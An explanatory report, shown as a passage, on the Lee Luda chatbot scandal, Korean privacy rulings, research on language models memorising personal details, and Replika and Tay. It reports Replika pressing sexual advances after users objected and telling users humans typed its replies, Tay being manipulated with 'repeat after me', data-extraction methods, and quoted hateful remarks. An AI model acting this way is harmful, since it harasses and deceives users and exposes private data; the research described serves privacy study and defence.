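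Yoon said that "even the experts did not agree" and that the debate had been more intense than ever before. The commission had consulted industry, lawyers, academics and civic groups, and its members discussed the case at several meetings. Yoon did not say who had argued what, but the published commentary gives some idea. Civic groups thought the 2020 amendments had already given companies too much freedom. Park thought companies had too little and wanted the legislature to define a fair use of data. Jeon and colleagues saw a real conflict between AI training and the rule that a company may use personal information only for its original purpose, which they describe as accepted worldwide. They looked for ways developers could comply with the rule.

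Five weeks after the Seoul judgment, on 18 July 2025, the Supreme Court of Korea held in *2024다210554 처리정지* (2025) that people cannot stop a company from pseudonymising their data. In October 2020, a customer of a mobile phone company had emailed it to forbid it from pseudonymising personal data for research, statistics or archiving. The company refused, and five customers sued. The Seoul High Court ruled against the company in December 2023, but the Supreme Court overturned that ruling and sent the case back.

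Open Net, a South Korean digital rights group, called the decision illogical. It argues that a person who makes such a request is exercising a right over data that the company has not yet pseudonymised, so the provision that removes people's rights over pseudonymised data shouldn't apply. It also points out that EU law limits those rights only where exercising them would hamper the research.

Together, the two rulings mean that someone in Hana's position may be unable to opt out in advance. Whether a company can train on her messages without asking would then depend on how well it has pseudonymised them and on what the courts accept as research.

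### The exemption passed in 2026

Park had also considered South Korea's regulatory sandboxes, which suspend certain rules for companies testing new products, as another solution. Park doubted that they suited a law that protects individual rights, and thought the legislature should deal with the matter directly. The National Assembly did so on 20 August 2026, when it passed an amendment that will let developers use personal information for AI beyond the original purpose of collection without asking each person for new consent.

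According to the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC)'s *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026), the amendment covers cases where developers can make little progress with pseudonymised or anonymised data alone, or where AI development in the public interest requires personal information. The developer must have collected the information lawfully, take stronger measures to protect it and disclose the use in its privacy policy. For sensitive data, it must also assess the risks and plan how to reduce them. The PIPC will review each use, but intends to speed up reviews of technologies that closely resemble those it has already examined. The amendment takes effect six months after promulgation, in late February 2027 at the earliest.

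Scatter Lab would have had trouble meeting these conditions. It had not lawfully collected the children's data or the information about users' sex lives. It would also have had to explain why a chatbot needs real names and phone numbers. The commission's examples of projects that have needed such data are systems that detect fraudulent phone calls and robots that navigate on their own. Shin & Kim report that the industry's complaints were mainly about video, audio and images, which often lose their value for training once a developer disguises the people in them. Text messages lose much less. If "Call Priya if you get lonely" becomes "Call [name] if you get lonely", a model can learn almost as much from it.

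From 2027, the amendment will nevertheless let a developer with a lawfully collected archive and a good enough reason seek approval from the PIPC instead of from its customers. Scatter Lab lost in 2021 because its customers had not agreed to the use of their messages for Luda. Under the amendment, customers may find out about such use from the privacy policy, the same kind of document that the PIPC found inadequate in Luda's case.

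## How do personal details get from private messages into a chatbot's replies?

A retrieval chatbot may repeat a stored message, and a generative chatbot may memorise a detail in training and reproduce it later. A developer may also publish part of the data. Scatter Lab's chatbot Lee Luda repeated customers' messages, and the company published some of them. Most of the evidence on memorisation comes from experiments in which researchers plant details in training data and check whether the model reproduces them.

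### Repeating a stored sentence

Any detail left in a retrieval chatbot's response database can reach a user unchanged. Filters help, but in a large database even a small error rate leaves many details behind. Suppose, for illustration, that one sentence in 100 contains an identifying detail and that the filter catches 99.9% of these sentences. A database of 100 million sentences, the size of Luda's, would still hold 1,000 of them. For the expected number to fall below one, the filter would have to miss fewer than one in a million of the sentences with identifying details.

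How many of the 1,000 reach users depends on how the bot picks its replies. Choi reported that Luda had held 70 million conversations by early January 2021. If we count each conversation as one reply and assume the bot was equally likely to pick any sentence, about 700 replies would have contained an identifying detail. But a retrieval chatbot's scoring model has learned which sentences people send in answer to which questions, so when a user asks the bot where it lives, sentences with addresses score higher. A developer who checks a random sample of replies before launch will therefore underestimate the risk.

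Names are especially hard to filter. The bot's own name, "Iruda", for example, is also the Korean verb for "to achieve". A filter that deleted the word everywhere to catch people with that name would also damage ordinary sentences that use the verb.

Koo reported that Scatter Lab defended its database partly by saying that it consisted of separate, independent sentences. This offers some protection because the bot chose each reply from the whole database, so two replies in a row usually came from different women. If it gave a name in one reply and an address in the next, they probably belonged to different people. But someone who asks a friend to transfer money often puts the account number and the holder's name in the same message, and an address identifies a home even without a name.

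### What Lee Luda revealed

Bu reported leaks of real names and detailed addresses. Customers of Science of Love also told of other details. Choi writes that they said they had seen bank account numbers with the holders' names, and Kang writes that they said they had seen phone numbers. In *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data*, Kim states such leaks as fact but cites no screenshot or official finding. All of these reports seem to be based on what users said they had seen.

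The evidence is strongest for names, because Scatter Lab admitted that its filters had missed some. It is weaker for phone and account numbers, because the company claimed to have deleted all numbers. If it did so throughout the response database, only account numbers written out in words could have got through. The evidence for addresses is in between, because a Korean address without its digits can still name the district, neighbourhood and apartment complex.

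A genuine screenshot of Luda giving out an address is stronger evidence of a leak than it would be for most chatbots today, because Luda could output an address only if a real person had written it in a message, while a generative chatbot can make up a plausible one. The screenshot still wouldn't show whose address it was. Someone would have to search the database to trace the reply to a particular chat, which is one reason the plaintiffs asked the court to preserve the database.

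The PIPC objected that the company had not pseudonymised the sentences in its response database. This supports the users' reports but doesn't confirm each one, because it doesn't establish which sentences users received.

### The files on GitHub

Scatter Lab also exposed messages directly. From October 2019 to January 2021, it kept a sample of KakaoTalk conversations online alongside its AI models on GitHub, the code-sharing site. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the sample consisted of 1,431 messages and revealed 22 first names, 34 locations, people's gender and whether they were friends or romantic partners. The files went online about four months before the company began using its customers' messages for Luda.

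Scatter Lab acknowledged the problem late on 13 January 2021, five days into the scandal. According to Cho, in *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy*, the company said the published code had included samples for internal testing. It put the samples at 100 conversations with about 1,700 sentences, somewhat more than the PIPC later counted. It had used an automatic filter to remove real names, but the filter had missed some. The company apologised for exposing "potentially sensitive information" and made the files private.

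Accounts of the decision disagree about the 34 locations. The Future of Privacy Forum writes that they did not include districts and neighbourhoods, while Jo and Park both describe them as names of districts and neighbourhoods. Park was writing in Korean for a law journal, so the English summary probably contains a translation error. The difference matters because far fewer people share a first name within one neighbourhood than across Seoul, where thousands may.

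These messages were also easier to link to each other than Luda's replies were, because the sample contained whole conversations, averaging about 14 messages each by the PIPC's count. A reader could combine a first name from one line with a neighbourhood from another and the fact that the two people were a couple. A colleague or former partner could recognise the couple from these details, though a stranger might learn little.

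The files also show roughly how well the company's automatic filter worked. It missed 22 names in 1,431 messages, or about one name in every 65 messages. At that rate, a database of 100 million sentences would contain about 1.5 million names. The company may have improved the filter before it built Luda's database, and a first name alone rarely identifies anyone. Even so, the assumption of one identifying detail per 100,000 sentences now looks low.

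Making the files private stopped new downloads but did not remove copies that people had already made. Developers collect training text from public sites such as GitHub, so a message from Science of Love could in principle end up in a chatbot whose makers have never heard of the app.

### The claim that a leak was impossible

Two days after it admitted to the GitHub files, Scatter Lab announced that there was "absolutely no risk of personal information leakage" from Luda. According to Koo's report, the company reasoned that it had de-identified the database, that the model had learned only conversation patterns from de-identified data, and that the AI stored this data as vectors, which are lists of numbers.

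This argument failed regardless of how the model stored the data, because the PIPC found in April that the company had neither deleted nor encrypted the names, phone numbers and addresses in its training messages.

The point about vectors was weak anyway, because Luda also needed the sentences in readable form to send them to users. Its model used its numbers to score sentences, so it could not have written out a phone number by itself. A generative chatbot has no database of sentences and produces text from its numbers alone. If training has adjusted them closely enough to one person's phone number, the model can reproduce it, as researchers had demonstrated well before Luda's launch.

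### How researchers measure memorisation

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, proposed a way to measure how far a model has memorised a secret. They added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news and trained a language model on it. They then calculated how probable the model rated this sentence, and the same sentence with every other nine-digit number. Nothing in financial news makes one random number more likely than another, so if the planted number ranked among the most probable, the model must have memorised it.

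The researchers list all the possible secrets from most to least probable and find the true secret's position, or rank. Its exposure is

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret).

There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. The table gives the exposure for several ranks.

| Rank of the true number | Exposure in bits |
|---|---|
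| 1 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0 |

Each additional bit halves the number of guesses that someone with access to the model needs. Without the model, a person would need about 500 million guesses on average to find the number, but a person who works down the model's list needs 1,000 if the number is ranked 1,000th.

In the experiment, the model ranked the planted number first, making it about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed by a single digit. The model was tiny by today's standards, with about 600,000 parameters, and much smaller than the text it had learned from, so it could not have stored all of that text.

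Exposure is a better measure of the risk from someone looking for a secret than of the risk of an accidental leak. The planted number had high exposure and began with 2, but after the words "The random number is", the model's most probable next digit was 0. A systematic search could find the number, but it would probably never have come up in casual chat.

Carlini and colleagues also tested real secrets, using emails that Enron employees had sent. They trained a separate model on the messages of each employee who had emailed at least one credit card or social security number. They recovered three of the ten numbers they list, two credit card numbers and one social security number. This setup is fairly close to a chatbot built from one person's messages, although the researchers knew what kind of number they were looking for.

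### The test on Gmail's Smart Compose

The results were much more reassuring for Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that suggests how to finish a sentence. Google trained it on the emails of millions of users, so it could suggest a phrase memorised from one person's mail to someone else. Carlini and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, planted phrases of five or seven random words in the training data. Each phrase appeared between one and 10,000 times among about a billion word sequences.

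The rarest phrases had negligible exposure. Even a phrase that appeared 10,000 times had an exposure of only 10, so it ranked in about the top thousandth of comparable phrases. The researchers could not recover it at that level. They attribute the low values to the huge amount of text, because the model is trained on each phrase fewer times than a model that goes through a small collection repeatedly.

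Scatter Lab's 9.4 billion messages are closer in scale to Gmail than to one Enron employee's mailbox, so a generative chatbot trained on all of them in a single pass might memorise few details that appeared only once. But developers now usually start with a general language model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller collection of their own text, often in several passes. The Smart Compose result is a poor guide to that kind of training.

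### How often a detail appears

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) ran the most direct recent test of the effect of repetition in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to about 75,000 training examples, with each one appearing between one and 50 times, and fine-tuned four small models on this data. They then gave each model the words that preceded a detail in the training data and checked whether it produced the detail.

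Researchers using Meta's Llama 3.2 1B recovered 16% of the details that appeared five times in the training data, 64% of those that appeared ten times and 95% of those that appeared 20 times. With Google's Gemma 3 1B, a model of about the same size, they recovered almost none of the details that appeared ten times and 62% of those that appeared 50 times. Developers therefore can't assume that a fixed number of repetitions is safe for every model.

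Different details appeared at different frequencies in this experiment, so some might have been easier to memorise. To rule this out, Noor and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on the same 50 details at each frequency. They recovered none of the details when each appeared once, 36% at five repetitions, 90% at ten and 98% at 50. This is strong evidence that repetition itself causes the leak.

The percentages would probably be lower for a normal chatbot. Noor and colleagues trained the models partly to pick personal details out of text and write them down, and their test supplied the exact words that came before each detail. A stranger talking to a companion chatbot would rarely know those words, though a former partner might remember some of them.

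Private messages contain a lot of repetition of this kind. Hana may mention Priya's loneliness remedy once, but over the years she will send her own address to many friends and type Tom's name hundreds of times. The messages containing these details differ, so a developer who deletes duplicate messages will leave most of the repetition.

However, repetition is a poor guide to which details will leak from real documents. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues fine-tuned models on 26,306 discharge summaries from a Munich hospital for *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026). How often a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often a model reproduced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the researchers made each training step about ten times larger.

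I see no real conflict between the two results.

Noor and colleagues varied only the number of repetitions, but in the hospital records a name's frequency was correlated with its position in the document and its usefulness for the task. Szep and colleagues suspect that position and usefulness matter more than frequency. If they are right, a nickname that opens every message may be less likely to leak than a name that helps the model predict what comes next.

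The hospital study is also relevant to people like Tom. The patients' names appeared only in the text that the models received, and their task was to write other text, such as a follow-up plan. Fine-tuning still made Llama 3.2 1B more confident when it predicted the names. Exact recovery was rare, and that model completed only one name correctly in the standard test. If a developer trains a chatbot to produce only Hana's side of a chat, details from Tom's side are probably safer, but not completely safe.

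In *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied models fine-tuned on conversations about restaurants, hotels and trains. At every turn, these models summarize what the customer has asked for so far. Developers split each conversation into one training example per turn, so a detail the customer gives only once, in the first turn of a ten-turn conversation, usually appears in all ten summaries in the training data.

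The researchers had the bots generate summaries and picked the 100 that looked most like training data. When they gave the bots no details to start from, up to 42% of these matched a real customer's summary. When they supplied part of a real summary, the best result was above 70%. These figures measure how often the researchers' best guesses were right, not what share of all the conversations could be recovered.

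Intimate chats may be harder to recover than bookings. Zhang and colleagues found that memorisation weakens when many different replies fit the same context, and almost anything can follow "I can't face dinner tonight". A companion chatbot also doesn't normally write a summary at each turn. But if its developer trains it on the whole conversation up to each reply, including the earlier messages, the same early details will appear repeatedly in the training data.

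### Training passes and model size

Carlini and colleagues found that memorisation starts early in training. In one test, a planted number was already eight times as probable as a random alternative after a single pass through the data. Its exposure peaked at about the point where the model performed best on new text. Stopping training at that point, as developers often do, therefore did not prevent memorisation.

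Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, examined this in newer models. They split a collection of documents in half and trained a separate model on each half. If the model trained on a person's phone number gave it a much higher probability than the other model did, they counted the difference as memorisation. The documents were student essays, invented job applications and medical cases.

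Memorisation kept rising after the models had reached their best performance on new text, and levelled off only after about ten times as many passes through the training data. Stopping training earlier prevented much of it, but helped least with rare details in otherwise predictable text, such as the name in "Call Priya if you get lonely". A model can learn that name only from the chat it appears in, even though thousands of chats can teach it that people suggest calling a friend.

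Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also found more memorisation when datasets were small. A generative bot that imitates one dead friend from a few thousand texts is therefore at greater risk of memorising its training data than a bot trained on billions of messages from strangers.

Findings on the effect of model size are mixed. *SOFT* (2025) reports that leakage grows with both model size and the number of passes over the training data, and that one pass is enough for a significant effect. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds more memorisation in larger models, but only when fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. When developers adjust only the prompt that steers the model, memorisation stays low at every size. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues saw no consistent effect of size as long as training stopped when the model performed best on new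 text.

Part of the disagreement may come from when the researchers stopped training. If larger models fit their training data faster, they will memorise more in the same number of passes. The studies also measure different things. Both of the 2025 papers test whether someone can tell that a text was in the training data, which is easier than getting the model to write it out. Noor and colleagues compared the two directly and found that a good score on the easier test did little to predict which details they could recover. Even the exposure measure helped only modestly. Given one detail that leaked and one that didn't, it ranks the leaked one higher about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

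The easier test can still matter for private messages. If someone can confirm that Hana's conversation was in a relationship app's data, they learn that she was worried enough about Tom to upload it.

Many companies train a chatbot again after fine-tuning, using people's ratings of its replies, but this does not reliably remove what the model has memorised. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes research in which models often retained text memorised during fine-tuning after the later training, but memorised little of the data used in that later stage. For an app like Replika, this suggests that users' messages are a greater risk than their ratings of its replies.

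### Telling a leak from a guess

A generative chatbot can give a correct name without having memorised it. When Szep and colleagues ran their test on models that had never trained on the hospital's records, Google's Gemma 3 12B still completed names correctly 51 times, compared with 40 times after fine-tuning on the records. Before fine-tuning, the model had presumably guessed common names or copied them from the prompt.

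Researchers can tell whether a chatbot memorised a personal detail or guessed it by comparing the chatbot with a model trained without the private messages. Users of a commercial chatbot can't make this comparison. A woman who saw her own address in a reply would have good reason to be suspicious, but she would need the developer's data or models to find out how it got there.

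## Where did the chatbots' prejudiced and sexual remarks come from?

A prejudiced reply from Luda is as hard to trace to its source as an address the bot repeated. People who saw the screenshots in January 2021 knew what the bot had sent, but they didn't know who had originally written the sentence, what that person had been writing about, or why the system had picked it.

Luda's best-known remark is about lesbians. The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021) quotes it as "I really hate them, they look disgusting", followed by a comment that it is creepy. When a user asked about Black people, Luda answered that they "look creepy", according to Bu. The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it ‘really hates lesbians’* (2021) reports that the bot used a racial slur for Black people in another chat and expressed hatred of trans people.

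Translation makes some of the remarks hard to judge. In Bu's account, Luda replied that disabled people have no choice but to die, while in PinkNews' *AI chatbot Lee Luda pulled after it started ‘really hating’ lesbians* (2021), the bot said it would "rather die" than have a disability. Both are ugly, but only Bu's version is a judgement on other people's lives. They may be two readings of the same reply, because Korean speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence.

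### Prejudice in the messages

Luda could send only sentences from its response database, so a person had written every word of these replies. But the remark about lesbians doesn't name them, so the young woman who wrote it may have been talking about something else. Suppose Hana once texted Tom about the centipedes in her bathroom: "I really hate them, they look disgusting." If the system picks that sentence when a stranger asks about lesbians, the reply is hateful even though Hana's message was not. The racial slur is better evidence of prejudice in the messages because it refers to a racial group in any conversation, although its writer could have been quoting someone else.

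Private chats contain prejudice. For *Unethical Expressions in Messenger Talks for Interactive Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Go, Nam and Song searched about 1.4 million words of messenger conversations that South Korea's National Institute of Korean Language had compiled in 2019. They found 3,044 unethical expressions, of which 2,769 were swear words, 172 were hateful or discriminatory, 74 were aggressive and 29 were sexual. Most of the discriminatory text was about nationality and race, followed by gender.

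That is about one discriminatory expression in every 8,000 words. If the 100 million messages in Luda's database averaged three words each, the same rate would give roughly 37,000 of them before filtering. The real number could be quite different, because Luda's messages came from relationship apps, while the institute's conversations were mostly about everyday subjects such as food, travel and shopping.

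The form of these expressions matters as much as their number. A swear word is usually a single word, but the discriminatory expressions averaged almost eight words and often ran over several messages. In one example from Go and colleagues, someone warns a friend never to go to China, the friend asks why, and the answer is that it's really dirty. A keyword filter would miss this exchange because none of its words is offensive by itself. And if a company splits such a conversation into separate sentences, as Scatter Lab did, "really dirty" loses its subject and can be used as a reply about anyone.

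### How a selector can make a rare remark common

Oh finds it hard to argue that straight couples' chats are full of hatred towards gay people, but they didn't need to be for the chatbot to make hateful remarks. Daum News' *Lee Lu-da outed as AI Frankenstein's monster* quotes a blog post in which Scatter Lab described its system as one that "finds the best responses depending on the context". "Best" here means the sentence that scores highest for fitting the conversation. Unless the developer adds some other rule, the system will choose a cruel sentence over a kind one that fits slightly less well.

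This kind of selector also doesn't reflect how common an opinion is. If 1,000 women had each written a sentence about lesbians and one of those sentences was hateful, a bot that picked among them at random would show the hateful one to about one user in 1,000. But if the bot always sends the highest-scoring sentence, and the hateful one scores highest for a common question, everyone who asks that question will see it. Short, emphatic sentences may score well because friends who ask each other "What do you think of her?" usually want a definite answer.

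People also tend to agree with the friends and partners they text, so a model trained on their chats may learn to score agreement highly. One conversation in the Luda screenshots collected for *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2022) looks very much like an example of this. A user told Luda to stop being a feminist, and Luda answered, "I was just about to stop it!" The user insulted feminism and Luda agreed. When the user asked why it had been a feminist at all, it replied that it wanted the user's love.

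Luda might have agreed just as readily with a user who praised feminism, so its agreement here doesn't show an opinion about feminism. It also didn't agree completely, since a moment later it called the user's words "somewhat scary". But agreeableness can't explain every remark. Bu describes users who simply asked Luda about lesbians or Black people, and those questions contained no opinion to agree with.

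### What users were trying to do

Luda was limited to its existing database, as Oh notes, so it did not learn its remarks from the people who talked to it. Many people nevertheless blamed the users. The Korea Herald's subheading describes Luda as having been "taught hate speech", and Go and colleagues write that both Luda and Microsoft's Tay learned unethical expressions from their users.

Users could still steer Luda by setting up a context in which an offensive or sexual sentence scored highest, but this affected only their own chats.

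The company's apology called Luda "a childlike AI that has just started talking with people." Oh objects that developers use this comparison to shift some of the responsibility to everyone who talks to the system. The comparison is also inaccurate, because Luda was repeating adults' sentences and had not begun to learn from its users.

Cho and colleagues offer the best public evidence of what users were doing. They collected screenshots posted between 1 and 8 January 2021 on a forum about Luda at DC Inside, a South Korean site similar to Reddit. They stopped when trolls began to flood the forum. After removing unreadable images, suspected fakes and posts with more than one screenshot, they had 639 conversations. Three researchers labelled each conversation by its subject and by what the user seemed to be testing, if anything.

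In *RICoTA*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025) turned this collection into a test of whether language models can recognise users' intentions. They dropped 30 conversations that the labellers had not agreed on. The remaining 609 divide as follows.

| User's purpose | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 300 | 49% |
| Technical test, such as typos or repeated sentences | 109 | 18% |
| Checking the bot's views on social issues | 70 | 11% |
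| Taming the bot or playing a dating game | 59 | 10% |
| Hate speech or harassment | 51 | 8% |
| Looking for private information | 20 | 3% |

Half of these users were just chatting, and about a third were trying to provoke, tame or pry. Cho and colleagues also found conversations in which Luda brought up controversial content first, with users who weren't trying to test it and who posted the result, astonished. They don't say how many there were, but even a few such cases show that provocation doesn't explain all of the remarks.

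The table doesn't measure how often Luda was prejudiced, because the labels describe the user's purpose and not the bot's reply. It is also a poor guide to Luda's users in general, because people post chats that are funny or shocking, or because they are proud of having outwitted the bot. Tests and startling replies are therefore probably much more common in the collection than they were in ordinary use. Choi, the reporter who covered the scandal, put the total at 70 million conversations by early January, so the researchers had about one in every 115,000.

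People who post screenshots choose where they begin, so they may leave out a leading question, or even an hour of steering, before a conversation that looks innocent. The collection also ends before the trolls arrived, so it probably understates deliberate abuse in Luda's last days. The 8% in the table therefore can't be read as the share of Luda's users who harassed it.

People found it hard to tell a user's purpose, even with the screenshot. The three labellers' agreement on purpose was 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When Choi and colleagues tried GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, it matched the human label only 38% of the time. It often labelled an exchange as a test when the labellers considered it ordinary conversation.

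### Evidence that could settle it

Someone with access to Scatter Lab's systems could have traced most of these remarks fairly quickly, starting by looking up the sentence in the database and reading the chat it came from. The prejudice was in the messages if the woman was writing about lesbians, but the selector created it if she was writing about something else, such as centipedes.

Next, an engineer could ask the bot the same question with only the group changed, replacing "lesbians" with "nurses" or "students". If the answer is hostile only for lesbians, the model has probably learned to connect the word with disgust, even if the sentence it picked was originally about something else. Varying the tone of the question would show whether the bot was merely going along with the user. Finally, the engineer could check the full log for what the user had typed beforehand, then ask the last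 question again in an empty chat. If the remark disappeared, the earlier messages had produced it.

Scatter Lab had the database, the model and the logs. The PIPC looked into the messages, but the published accounts of its decision cover consent and identifying details, not prejudice. Oh notes that the company never told the public whether Science of Love users had exchanged abusive or discriminatory messages. While Luda was online, for less than three weeks, anyone could have changed the group named in a question and compared the answers without asking the company. No study from that time seems to have done this systematically, and it was no longer possible after the shutdown.

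The public evidence suggests different explanations for the prejudiced and sexual remarks. Steering by users doesn't explain the prejudice well, because plain questions were reportedly enough to bring it out and Luda sometimes raised such subjects itself. The messages and the selector probably produced it together, but outsiders can't estimate how much each contributed. Steering explains much more of the sexual conversations, since users wrote guides to producing them, but those guides worked so well partly because of whose messages Luda was using.

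### A young woman's messages and persona

Scatter Lab gave different reasons for making Luda a young woman. Kim Jong-yoon said in January 2021 that the company was considering both a male and a female chatbot, and the female one had simply come out first. Yaeji Choi, the company's chief product officer, said in a broadcast interview that most of the development team were women, who expected to be better at creating a female character. She added that the main audience was teenage girls and women in their twenties and thirties. Oh, who quotes the interview, is not persuaded, since the chief executive, the co-founders and most of the engineers were men. Oh sees Luda as a stereotype that suits male fantasies.

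The bot could send only messages that suited its persona, a female student. The company later described removing text that did not fit, such as talk of military service or professional work. The chats had come from apps for people who wanted to understand a romantic interest, so the remaining messages leaned heavily towards how young women write to men they like.

This helps explain why, as Cho and colleagues observed, Luda often seemed to enjoy insulting or offensive sexual talk. When a stranger made a sexual advance, the best-fitting replies were probably ones that women had sent to their boyfriends. Those women had been answering someone they had chosen, but Scatter Lab's system used their replies to answer people who were trying to degrade the character. Luda could also rebuff users, and in one conversation it told a user who had mocked its height to go away.

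The service also encouraged closeness by giving Luda an intimacy level that was supposed to rise as a conversation became more intimate. One user passed on a tip that threatening to leave would raise it.

Kim Jong-yoon argued that people swear at and sexually harass an AI much the same whether it is male or female. Testing this would require a male Luda with a similar set of users, and Oh leaves open what would have happened. But even if the users had behaved identically, a bot built from young men's messages would have answered them differently.

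The choice may also have affected the prejudice. In messages selected to sound like a straight young woman talking to her boyfriend, lesbians would mostly be mentioned by other people, so few of the candidate replies to a question about lesbians would have been written by lesbians.

### Would public messages have been any better?

Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016, became notorious for racist and antisemitic posts, although it was not built from private chats. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues, 2020) reports that Microsoft started it off with public data and material from improvisational comedians. The bot then added its new conversations to a database and trained on them. Users discovered that if they typed "repeat after me", Tay would repeat a phrase and add it to its vocabulary. Microsoft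 blamed a coordinated attack by some users. Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets in its 16 hours online.

Users did teach Tay, which they could not do with Luda. Microsoft's similar Chinese chatbot, Xiaoice, had already held 40 million conversations without a major problem. Rivas and colleagues conclude that Twitter was a bad place to release a bot that learned from its users. That is plausible, although Tay and Xiaoice also differed in language and country.

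SimSimi, an older South Korean chatbot, lets users teach it more directly, by typing in a message and the reply they want it to give. When such a bot is rude, it may be repeating something a user deliberately taught it rather than something from a private conversation.

A chatbot can therefore pick up prejudice without any private messages. But privacy seems to change the kind of prejudice developers have to deal with. People who post abusive comments under news articles disguise banned words with odd spellings to get past filters. Private chats have no list of banned words, and Go and colleagues found fewer disguised words in them. None of the discriminatory remarks they found was aimed at the other person in the conversation. People were talking to friends of similar age, sex and background, and disparaged outsiders in passing.

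People may hardly notice when they use hateful language in private messages. Go and colleagues cite a survey by South Korea's National Human Rights Commission in which people reported meeting hate speech most often in comments on news articles. Among online settings, they reported it least often in private messengers. Among offline settings, they reported it most often in broadcasting, yet Go and colleagues had found more unethical expressions in messenger chats than in broadcasts.

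A developer who replaces couples' chats with public comments may therefore end up with open hostility instead of casual prejudice. The bigger advantage of public text is that outsiders can examine it. When a bot trained on Reddit says something hateful, researchers can search Reddit for the source, but searching a private archive would intrude further on the people in it.

### Unwanted sexual remarks from Replika

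Replika's users complained that the bot harassed them, the opposite of the problem with Luda. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, collected 154,315 English-language reviews from Google's US app store, dated September 2017 to October 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews and kept the 35,105 that an automatic classifier judged negative. They used GPT-3.5, another OpenAI model, to pick out 1,040 that seemed to complain of sexual harassment by the bot, then read these, rejected 240 and analysed the remaining 800.

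A review could fall into more than one category. In 177 reviews, the bot kept making advances after the user had objected. Unwanted photos or requests for photos came up in 106, and 93 complained that the bot flirted to sell a subscription. In 85, a safety feature had failed. Some of these users had voted down the bot's replies, typed "stop" or chosen a setting such as "friend" or "brother", but the advances continued. The bot had become sexual almost at once in 79 reviews, and 23 concerned role-play. The largest group, 317, gave too little detail to classify. Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors.

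These figures describe complaints, so we can't use them to estimate what share of users had the experience. Many people never write a review, and the researchers deliberately looked for negative ones. But 800 separate accounts, many describing the same few patterns, are good evidence that the problem was real.

One Replika reviewer quoted by Namvarpour and colleagues reasoned that if the bot learned from its conversations, people must have turned it into "a big pervert". The idea is reasonable, since Replika did train on users' messages and ratings. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, wrote in 2021 that the app ran on a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 that the company had fine-tuned on user feedback. If people who enjoyed sexual conversations gave those conversations the most likes, this training could have made the bot more sexual towards everyone.

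Reviewers see only the messages the bot sends and have to rely on the company's account of how it learns. The same message could come from the web text that OpenAI used to train GPT-2, from a line that one of Replika's writers scripted, or from a deliberate product decision. Some reviewers wrongly believed that employees were typing the replies, because the bot had told them so.

The company's decisions explain part of the pattern better than the influence of other users does. Several reviewers received a blurred sexual picture followed by an offer to unblur it for money. A language model may learn to flirt from its users, but someone at the company had to create the pictures and the payment screen.

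The timing of the complaints also suggests that product changes contributed. Complaints increased around September 2022, when the app began letting its characters send selfies. They peaked at 2.97% of the month's reviews that December, when the app added erotic selfies from male characters, and fell sharply after the company restricted sexual features in early 2023. The peak came just before the press took up the story, so news coverage can't have caused it. Namvarpour and colleagues also link earlier increases to changes of language model, but that evidence is weaker because the number of users and the amount of scripted text were changing too.

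Users' messages may still have made Replika more sexual. Luka, which makes the app, could test this by sending the same harmless opening messages to versions of the model from before and after training on users' conversations, with the selfies and sales prompts switched off.

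## What have regulators decided about other chatbots that learn from private conversations?

Scatter Lab built Lee Luda from messages that people had sent each other. Other companion chatbots, such as Replika, learn from what users type to the bot, and regulators have been more willing to accept this. On 17 November 2026, Belgium's data protection authority let a company train on its users' ordinary conversations without asking for consent. On 4 December, the Irish regulator announced that training AI models on private messages between people breaks EU law.

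### The Belgian decision

The Belgian case was about an app in which people create their own chatbots. The complainants argued that the company had no valid legal ground for using personal data to train and run the chatbots. The Autorité de protection des données ordered that the app comply with the GDPR, as it announced in a press release, *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*.

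It treated ordinary conversation data and special category data separately. Special category data also includes details that only allow someone to infer, for example, a person's health.

For ordinary data, the authority accepted legitimate interest, for reasons that match the three steps of the EU test. It found that the company had a legitimate interest in making its bots' replies more coherent and relevant, and needed the conversations to do so. It also found that chatbot users can reasonably expect their conversations to be used this way, and that the company had put several safeguards in place.

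The company needed each user's explicit consent to use special category data, but did not have it. It had also told users too little about how it used both special category and ordinary data, although it updated its privacy policy on ordinary data during the proceedings.

The authority reprimanded the company and ordered it to correct both its training on sensitive conversations and what it tells users about that training. The company has four months, until about mid-March 2027. After that, it owes €1,000 a day for each breach it has not corrected.

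Either side can appeal within 30 days, so the decision isn't yet final. According to act legal's *Belgian DPA annual report 2025*, the court that hears appeals against the Belgian authority ruled in 25 cases that year and annulled the authority's decision wholly or partly in 13.

The finding that the company needed the conversations is probably the easiest to challenge, because the Facebook experiments suggest purpose-made dialogues as a less intrusive alternative. But the company has a stronger justification than Scatter Lab had. *Companionship without privacy* describes how developers train a second model, called a reward model, on people's preferences between possible replies, and then use its scores to improve the chatbot. A company that wants to know which of its own bot's replies confuse or bore people needs to see those replies and the messages that led to them.

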